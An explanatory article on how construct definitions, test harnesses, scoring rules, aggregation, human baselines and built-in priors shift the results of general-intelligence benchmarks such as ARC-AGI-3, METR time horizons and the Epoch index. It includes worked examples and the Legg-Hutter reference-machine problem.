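# How Assumptions and Scoring Choices Change the Results of General-Intelligence Benchmarks

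## What is a general-intelligence benchmark, and where do judgement calls enter?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks cover a single skill, such as repairing faulty code. A general-intelligence benchmark is meant to measure how far a system has come towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of ability that people have. Its makers usually publish the result as one number.

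Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes benchmarks as "de facto instruments of measurement", often designed without formal notions of validity, reliability or calibration. A thermometer maker can check a new thermometer against melting ice, but nobody has a known quantity of general intelligence to check a test against. The test and its published score therefore have to rest on judgement calls.

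In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and split each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Their example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Tests of general intelligence need a finer division because they involve more steps between the metric and the claim. The test makers define the construct (the property they want to measure), choose tasks, fix the test conditions, adopt a scoring rule, combine the task scores, set a threshold and then make a claim.

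### One model through the chain

In this example, the model M, the test and the numbers are invented. The test's makers define general intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems combined with the knowledge of an educated adult. Others would start from a different definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The makers write 20 puzzles and 20 factual questions based on their own definition. Another team with the same definition could have written 40 different items.

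Test conditions also affect the score. M solves 8 of the 20 puzzles when it sees only the current puzzle, and 12 when it also has a notepad that carries its remarks from one step to the next. The notepad is part of the harness, the software around a model during a test. Changing the harness can change a score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same puzzle test. Smaller settings also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, complains that testers often do not report their prompt or their temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), which makes it hard to explain why two published scores for one model differ.

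The makers let M keep its notepad. If they score each puzzle as solved or unsolved, M gets 60% on the puzzle half. But M needs twice as many moves as a typical person on every puzzle it solves. If they divide the person's moves by M's, each solved puzzle earns half credit and M gets 30%. If they square that ratio, each solved puzzle earns quarter credit and M gets 15%. M answers 18 of the 20 factual questions correctly, so it gets 90% on those under all three rules.

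Aggregation combines the scores from the two halves into a total. With pass-or-fail scoring, the plain average is 75%. A geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two scores) penalises unevenness and gives 73.5%. The makers base their threshold on a human baseline, which is the human performance they compare the model's score with. Their median tester gets 14 items right in each half, in the typical number of moves, and so scores 70% under all these rules. M scores higher, and the makers announce that it has matched the typical person.

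| Decision changed, one at a time | M | Human baseline | M at or above the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (notepad, pass or fail, plain average, median tester) | 75% | 70% | Yes |
| Definition: unfamiliar problems only | 60% | 70% | No |
| Conditions: no notepad | 65% | 70% | No |
| Scoring rule: squared ratio of moves | 52.5% | 70% | No |
| Aggregation: geometric mean | 73.5% | 70% | Yes |
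| Threshold: a strong tester | 75% | 85% | No |

Only the row without the notepad involves any difference in what M did. The others are different treatments of the same answers.

Even when there is an agreed threshold, passing it doesn't establish that a model has human-level general intelligence. That claim goes well beyond a result such as "M outscored the median tester on these 40 items." ARC Prize made this distinction when it called GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model is AGI.

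### Four kinds of instrument

Real tests of general intelligence differ on each of these points. The ARC-AGI series, from the ARC Prize Foundation founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, consists of puzzles the test-taker has not seen before. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The newest version therefore puts a system into small games without instructions and scores it by how many actions it needs compared with people.

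*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the tests that psychologists give to people. Its AGI score runs from 0 to 100%, where 100% represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gives equal weight to ten cognitive domains, from mathematics to long-term memory. These domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities supported by a century of statistical work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rightly separates this support for the theory from the later choices of how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them.

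METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours.

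Finally, some organisations build an index out of many existing benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler weighted average for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 includes nine evaluations and gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories. Such a total can combine widely different category scores. For example, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 alongside category scores from 13.0 to 40.6.

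General-intelligence benchmarks report results in units that cannot be converted into one another. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has an AGI score of 57%, a 50% time horizon that METR has reported as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and a value of 150 on the Epoch index. The 150 is a convention, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR ties ability to a quantity people can interpret, while Epoch gives that up to combine many benchmarks.

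### What can come between a score and its meaning

Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A benchmark can lack it even when every answer is marked correctly. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, more generally, that a machine that passes a test designed for people may still be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

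Bean and colleagues reviewed papers on language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers independently agreed only moderately. Tests of general intelligence are a small part of the benchmarks covered, but there is little reason to expect them to do better, since general intelligence is a harder construct to measure.

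A benchmark is saturated when its best scores are so near the top that it no longer separates systems. Epoch AI fits each benchmark with a curve that rises from 0 to 100% as capability increases. Models far above the benchmark's difficulty all score near 100%, models far below it all score near 0%, and only those in between spread out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which is why they built the statistical framework behind the Epoch index. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. They do not regard saturation as bad in itself. If the test was valid, saturation may mean that systems have mastered the task, but a test that was too small or too shallow may miss real differences between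 them.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The usual defence is to keep the test items private, but a developer can still generate millions of similar items from the public examples and train on those. The two earlier ARC-AGI tests encode colours as integers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The Foundation infers that the training data contained plenty of ARC-AGI material. It is reasonable to infer that the model was familiar with the format, but this does not establish that the private items leaked or how many points the familiarity was worth.

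### Sampling error

One source of uncertainty has a standard formula. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* items, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 43 problems and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/43) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65% (arithmetic for this reference). To halve the error, a tester needs four times as many items. The components of a single index can differ widely in precision because they have different numbers of items. Artificial Analysis uses 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.9 for AA-Omniscience (arithmetic for this reference). Repeated runs average out a model's tendency to answer the same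 question differently on different occasions, but they don't reduce the error that comes from having few questions.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The formula also assumes that the items were drawn at random from a larger pool, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling.

If the assumption holds, the standard error covers only the chance involved in which items were chosen, not the other steps in the chain. Model M scored 75% on 40 items, which gives a standard error of about 6.8 points, so its 5-point lead over the median tester was already weak evidence. Using ten thousand items of the same kind would shrink that error to less than half a point, but it would not settle whether M should have had a notepad or whether slow solutions deserve full credit.

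### Which conclusions survive

A measure whose results depend on its makers' choices can still support a conclusion if that conclusion holds under the defensible alternatives. The conclusion that M matches the median tester fails in three of the five alternative rows above. But in all five, M falls short of the strong tester, who gets 85% under every rule, and is better at facts than at puzzles.

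The alternative must be defensible. A test of facts alone would put M, at 90%, above the strong tester, but hardly anyone would defend it as a test of general intelligence. It is reasonable to require that an alternative have a rationale that someone could state before knowing whose score it raises.

Researchers call this kind of recomputation a sensitivity analysis, and some published conclusions have held up under it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the Epoch index to measure capability. The results for its first two hypotheses kept the same sign when the auditors substituted the Artificial Analysis index, though they could do this for only 55% of the papers, and the effect sizes could still have changed. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite and new testing software, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new values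 generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but this is weaker evidence of stability if those intervals were wide.

In their study of saturation, Akhtar and colleagues replaced *n* in the standard error with its square root, so that a test of 400 items counts as one of 20. This was to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. When they went back to the plain formula, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". A larger *n* gives a smaller error, so a given gap between the leading models looks more real and the benchmark looks less saturated. Under the plain formula, the count of 29 saturated benchmarks could therefore stay the same or fall, but not rise.

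## How do the priors built into a test change who scores well?

The invented model M got 60% on unfamiliar puzzles and 90% on factual questions, an average of 75%. If its testers had written three puzzles for every factual question, the same abilities would have earned it 67.5%, which is less than the median tester's 70%. The mix of tasks is a prior in the sense of a weighting of possible tasks before testing. The factual questions also involve a prior in another sense, the knowledge that a test assumes in its taker, because nobody can answer them without the schooling of an educated adult. (People also have prior degrees of belief about AI when they see a result, but those affect how they read a score, not the score itself.)

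### Weighting every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid picking tasks by counting all of them. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula for the universal intelligence of an agent *π*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

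The agent *π* is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment *μ* responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

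Since *E* is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights are meant to ensure that agents that reason this way do well on average. They depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

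By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling input from the human senses, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as high as people.

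*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The definition is also hard to turn into a usable test because no program can compute *K* exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

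### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Chess is a simple environment in a language that has a one-word command for it. Legg and Hutter therefore have to measure all lengths on one reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program).

Changing the machine has only a limited effect on complexity. The new machine can run the old machine's programs through an interpreter, a program that imitates the old machine. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, no environment's complexity rises by more than *c* bits. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. With a 10-bit interpreter in each direction, an environment's weight could rise or fall by a factor of up to 2^10, or 1,024 (arithmetic for this reference), and some environments could gain weight while others lose it.

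Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose agents X and Y face three environments, which two reference machines weight differently. The numbers are invented, and each set of weights is scaled to sum to 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
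| Agent Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

If the weight of environment 2 is fixed at 0.3, X leads only when the weight of environment 1 is above about 0.42. If X had done better in all three environments, no weighting could have put Y ahead.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such reversals can extend to any computable policy, meaning any way of behaving that a program could carry out. For any such policy and any margin, however small, some reference machine puts the policy within that margin of the highest attainable score, even if the policy is to do nothing.

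An environment could behave like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent does nothing, then give zero reward forever after the agent's first action. On a machine where this environment has a very short program, it gets nearly all the weight. Every other environment keeps a little weight, as the definition requires, but an agent that acts can get almost no reward overall. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They also construct a case in which AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises universal intelligence for a given set of weights, scores close to zero under a different machine while other agents score close to 1. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

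Their result is weaker than that phrase suggests. It shows that for each policy some machine gives it a high score, but not that the machines people would actually choose give very different scores. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. This expectation is plausible, but they did not prove it.

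It has also proved hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to require short interpreters between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement may not exclude rigged machines either. For a margin of 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that a rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one with an interpreter of only 7 bits (calculated for this reference). The interpreter in the other direction gets longer as the favoured policy gets more complicated, so it may also be short for a simple policy such as doing nothing.

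The problem is less serious for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors when the task is only to predict a computable sequence. A predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, but an agent that has to act may never try the action that would correct a bad prior.

Another reply is to restrict the class of environments. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their negative results for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the full state and can always return to any state it has left. In these environments, an agent that plans far enough ahead eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start, whatever its initial weights. But this may take much longer than any test lasts. The restriction also gives zero weight to every environment with irreversible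 mistakes, which is itself a strong prior.

The theorem does not make every ranking arbitrary, because nobody would defend a machine designed to reward doing nothing. But it does show that a formal definition cannot supply neutral weights without a further judgement about which tasks matter. Test makers make that judgement when they decide how many items of each kind to write or, as with the AGI score, how much each domain should count. On a finite test of a few hundred tasks, one system may well beat another on every kind of task, and then the weights don't affect which one ranks higher. Leike and Hutter prove that this cannot happen across all computable environments, where no policy is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere.

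### Chollet's alternative

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says that the value of one range of tasks over another is subjective. He gives up on a universal weighting and recommends the range that matters to people. His examples show how much measured human ability depends on the range chosen. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions but unable to do it in four. A test of longest routes and four-dimensional packing would rate human intelligence very low.

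Knowledge, similarly, helps only in environments that it fits. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent with no knowledge of the Earth. Google's driving system would do far better than that agent on the road, but worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. A test based on driving therefore favors agents that already know about roads.

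Chollet's worry is that developers can use knowledge to "buy" skill. With enough built-in rules or training data, a system can reach almost any level at a known task without being able to cope with a new one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out the averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

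and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The value is the subjective importance of the task. Priors are the share of the shortest solution that the system's starting state already supplies, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

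Suppose, as an invented example, that two systems reach the same skill on a task, with value and skill both set to 1. The first starts with priors of 0.1, needs experience of 0.2 and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its contribution is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has practised similar tasks for months. It starts with priors of 0.7, needs experience of 0.1 and faces a difficulty of 0.2, so its contribution is 0.2/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score, but by Chollet's definition the first shows eight times as much intelligence on this task.

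Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real system, because it uses the lengths of shortest programs, which are not computable. It also requires a reference machine. Chollet's practical solution is to hold priors roughly constant by using tasks that require only knowledge all people have, and by comparing only systems with similar priors. Strictly applied, this would exclude most of the systems now tested on his benchmark. Chollet wrote that developers should not benchmark systems with more extensive priors in this way, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet surely has them.

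### What ARC assumes

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, was Chollet's attempt to put this into practice. The ARC Prize Foundation now calls it ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to move a red object until it touches a blue one.

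The tasks assume what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of concepts that people have from very early in life. Chollet lists four kinds:

- Objects: things hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact.
- Goals: some things act with a purpose.
- Numbers: small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Geometry and topology: shapes have symmetries, and one thing can be inside another.

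This list is not fully settled. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the theory began with four main systems and a possible fifth for social cognition, and has since grown to six. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) notes that ARC uses only part of human core knowledge. The environments in *ARC-AGI-3* are based on a slightly different list, which has a separate item for basic physics but none for numbers. Chollet considered it a weakness of ARC that nobody yet knows exactly which knowledge is innate or whether his tasks capture it.

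The account of where core knowledge comes from has changed too. In 2019 Chollet called it innate, but in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that children acquire it very early, typically before the age of four, and that all people share it. If so, human test-takers have had years of experience that the test does not count, and a machine needs some equivalent. Chollet and his co-authors say that the 400 public training tasks expose test-takers to all the core knowledge they need. Providing these tasks is reasonable, but it makes learning core knowledge hard to distinguish from practising for the test.

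### Are people and machines on an equal footing?

The task format favours people. They see a coloured picture, while a language model usually receives the grid as an array of integers. In a 30-by-30 grid written out row by row, each cell is 30 places from the one directly below it, so a vertical line that a person sees at a glance is scattered through the model's input. If the cells were rearranged by a fixed rule, the grid would contain the same information, but most people would probably struggle to solve the task. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem in animal research. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, but experimenters tend to design tests around human senses.

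Chollet could answer that he set out to measure a human-like intelligence and that two-dimensional grids are among the tasks humans can do. This justifies the format, but a low score is still ambiguous because a model that fails may reason badly or may have trouble reconstructing the picture. A high score is not ambiguous in this way, since the model succeeded despite any trouble with the picture.

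People also bring experience from their upbringing to the test. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3 without selecting them for experience with puzzles, which is a fairer sample than the three high-IQ people who checked the original ARC tasks. Still, they had lived with screens, and many had presumably played video games. ARC Prize tried to keep such experience from helping by leaving out letters, numerals, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and by avoiding resemblance to existing games. It also compared environments with one another, and regarded a pair as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This comparison guards against repetition within the test, but it reveals little about how much years of playing games help.

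Prior experience can also hurt. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models kept mistaking unfamiliar games for ones they knew from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and acted accordingly. Chollet's formula partly allows for this by counting only knowledge that is relevant to the solution, but it has no term for knowledge that misleads.

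### Training on tasks like those in the test

In his 2019 guidelines, Chollet wrote that a good benchmark should not let developers raise scores with unlimited training data, and that nobody should be able to practise for it in advance. He thought ARC came close to this, partly because its tasks were hard to generate artificially.

Developers found ways to prepare for ARC from its first competition, in 2020. That year's winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, so much of the relevant knowledge came from the developer. Something similar may be true of the newer games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a graph-based exploration method clearly outperformed leading language models. This result shows that the strategy suits the games, but it is weak evidence that the program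 is more intelligent than the models.

Later entrants generated their own training data. ARC Prize attributes the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 competitions to data augmentation (making altered copies of existing tasks) and adaptation during the test. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, made heavy use of synthetic data and scored 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which had no pretraining and no dataset, started afresh on each puzzle with a network of only 76,000 parameters and reached 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report both figures, though they may not come from the same set of tasks. Scoring the systems by Chollet's definition might narrow or even reverse the gap, but nobody can tell without measuring each system's priors and experience, which has not been done.

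Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training data covered a subject, and that this had created new forms of contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how such contamination could happen. A developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks in the ARC style, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. If the developer repeats this often enough, the model will have solved so many of the possible puzzles that a private puzzle is likely to resemble one of them. The Foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

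The Foundation believes this but has not established it, because Gemini's familiarity with the colour code does not show how much any model had practised. Chollet and colleagues still credit reasoning systems with genuine progress and some ability to adapt to new problems. There is good support for the narrower conclusion that keeping test items secret does not control for experience when developers can produce very similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore recommends that private tasks differ in kind from public ones.

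Practice is a valid objection to a claim about how efficiently a system learns, which is what Chollet wanted ARC to test. It is no objection if the claim is only that the system has a skill, since people practise too. A system that has learned to solve ARC puzzles from millions of examples does have the skill of solving them.

Prior practice can also affect scores on interactive games. ARC Prize says that action efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience with an environment a system needed, but the count starts only when the game does. It leaves out any similar games the model was trained on and any games the human testers had played before. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, in the harness that produced its near-perfect score, but ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't estimate how much earlier practice the model or the testers had. In spring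 2026, leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that practice on the older, static puzzles had not carried over. The public games have been available since then, so the later rise may reflect better general learning, practice on similar games, or both.

Having to read grids as numbers can make a model look worse at learning than it is, while practice on similar tasks during training can make it look better. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and their balance may differ from one model to the next.

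*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the broader objection that tests in the ARC style may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. Extensive practice makes this more likely, because it can raise a model's puzzle scores without improving its ability to learn anything else. In 2019, Chollet suggested a different design that would help to distinguish puzzle aptitude from general intelligence. A developer trains a system on a known game, and an independent arbiter then gives it altered versions that the developer has never seen, with new rules and not just new levels. The score is the amount of experience the system needs to reach a set standard in each version. Someone must still judge how different the altered games are from the original and from everything else in the system's training data.

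## How much can the scoring rule change a result?

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, whereas Chollet's altered games would count experience. The rule ARC-AGI-3 uses to convert the action count into a percentage can change a result by tens of points and can change which of two systems scores higher.

### One level, three scores

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels. For a level that the system completes, the basic score is

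*S* = (*h*/*a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. A level that the system doesn't complete scores 0. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a person who needs 10 actions and a system that needs 20, which earns quarter credit, as model M's slow solutions did. The table compares the squared rule with two simpler ones.

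| Actions taken, with a baseline of 10 | Completion | Plain ratio | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Without the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as a person would get half credit. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this is too generous and makes it hard to tell near-human play from much worse play. The Foundation also wants to penalise brute force, where a system blindly tries many options. It adapted its scoring rule from Success weighted by Path Length, a robotics measure that uses the plain ratio.

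The argument works for systems close to the human baseline. A system that takes 10 actions and one that takes 12 are 17 points apart under the plain ratio and 31 points apart under the square. But for systems that take 50 and 100 actions, squaring shrinks the gap from 10 points to 3. In general, squaring widens the gap between two systems only if their plain ratios add up to more than 1. The LessWrong forum user momom2 objects that the measure is most informative near human performance. This was a drawback at the launch in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. But momom2 goes too far in calling the measure almost binary, since a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline still gets a quarter of the credit.

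*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the rule penalises exploratory actions quadratically but does not penalise internal computation. The human testers also had to explore, since they were new to each game, so a system loses credit only when it uses more actions in total than they did. Ignoring computation is harder to justify, because a system that reasons for an hour before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. The Foundation acknowledges that time, computation, data and risk are also resources, and calls its reliance on actions alone an "opinionated decision". It argues that counting actions allows a direct comparison between people and machines, and it reports the cost of each run separately.

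### From levels to a total

Later levels count more toward a game's score. The Foundation illustrates this with a five-level game, although real games have at least six. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the first level contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last contributes 5/15. The first level is a tutorial that a system may pass by luck. A system that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays them. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

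Suppose system A completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, while system B matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The scores for these hypothetical systems were calculated for this report.

| Rule for each level | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 100% | 40% |
| Plain ratio | 50% | 40% |
| Squared ratio | 25% | 40% |

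B is ahead only because of the squaring. Someone who wants to know whether a system can work out unfamiliar games at all would probably prefer A, which solved the two hardest levels. The squared rule is easier to defend if wasted actions have serious consequences, as they would for a robot that can damage things.

A low total is also ambiguous. A system could score 6.7% on a five-level game by completing only the tutorial at the human pace, or by completing every level with 3.9 times as many actions as the baseline (calculated for this reference). Only the level-by-level results distinguish these very different abilities.

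The Foundation also limits actions. Because full runs of leading models can cost tens of thousands of dollars, it stops a system that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn no more than 4%. This is true of the level itself, but the levels come in order, so a stopped system can't reach the later ones. A system that needs six times the baseline on level 2 and matches the baseline on the other four levels would score 87% without the limit, but only 6.7% if its game ended on level 2 (arithmetic for this reference). This pattern may be rare, but one would expect it from a system that takes a long time to understand a game and then plays it well.

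### The revision of April 2026

In the original rule, the baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and each level's score was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline was now the median player and the cap was now 115%.

ARC Prize made both changes in response to problems it had found in the scores. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from reaching the lowest action count, however well they played afterwards. When a very efficient player had set the baseline, such bad luck lowered the score considerably. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the cap stopped the good levels from making up for the bad one.

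The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores, and the April version of the paper gives the new ones:

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 went from third place to first, but the two announced changes can't explain all the differences in scores. ARC Prize put their net effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI, yet none of the four models gained that much, and GPT 5.4's score fell. Neither change can lower the score for a given set of moves, because the median player never takes fewer actions than the second-best and a higher cap can only add credit. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 doesn't explain the fall either, since GPT 5.4's earlier score of 0.26 would round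 up to 0.3. Something else must have changed, perhaps the runs or the set of games, but the revised paper doesn't say what. The new rule alone may therefore not explain the change of leader.

The lead was tiny in any case. The Foundation tests leading models on 55 semi-private games. In a game with six levels, completing the tutorial at the human pace adds 1/21 of 1/55 to the total, or 0.09 percentage points (this report's calculation). Gemini led Claude by 0.12 points in March and trailed it by 0.10 in April, so each lead was worth about one tutorial level in one game. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) generally disregards scores below 5% on the previous benchmark because they probably reflect noise. The same caution seems appropriate here, although the two tests use different scoring rules.

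The baseline matters much more for a system that plays nearly as well as people. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 60 actions, and a model takes 30. The model scores 64% if the baseline is the second-best player and 100% if it is the median.

The baseline didn't change on levels that only two or three people completed. ARC Prize uses the upper median, which is still second place on those levels but third place when four or five people complete a level. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, which carries the most weight.

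The new cap is also ambiguous. The formula in the April paper limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132%, but the text gives a maximum of 115%. If a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take 1.2 times the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game if the maximum is 115%, or 1.7 times if it is 132% (calculated for this report). ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level, but under either maximum a system can score 100% without doing so.

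### Which people?

The "median player" in the revised rule is the median among only those who completed the level. ARC Prize's data for the public games cover 342 plays, and the player finished the game in only 145 of them (42%). In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished (all figures were counted for this reference). If the baseline included everyone who tried, the last levels of those 15 games would have no median action count.

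ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the "median tested human" on 96% of levels. That median leaves out everyone who failed a level, so it is a higher standard than the phrase suggests. If anything, the 96% figure understates how far Astra was ahead of a typical tester. It also doesn't show how many fewer actions Astra used.

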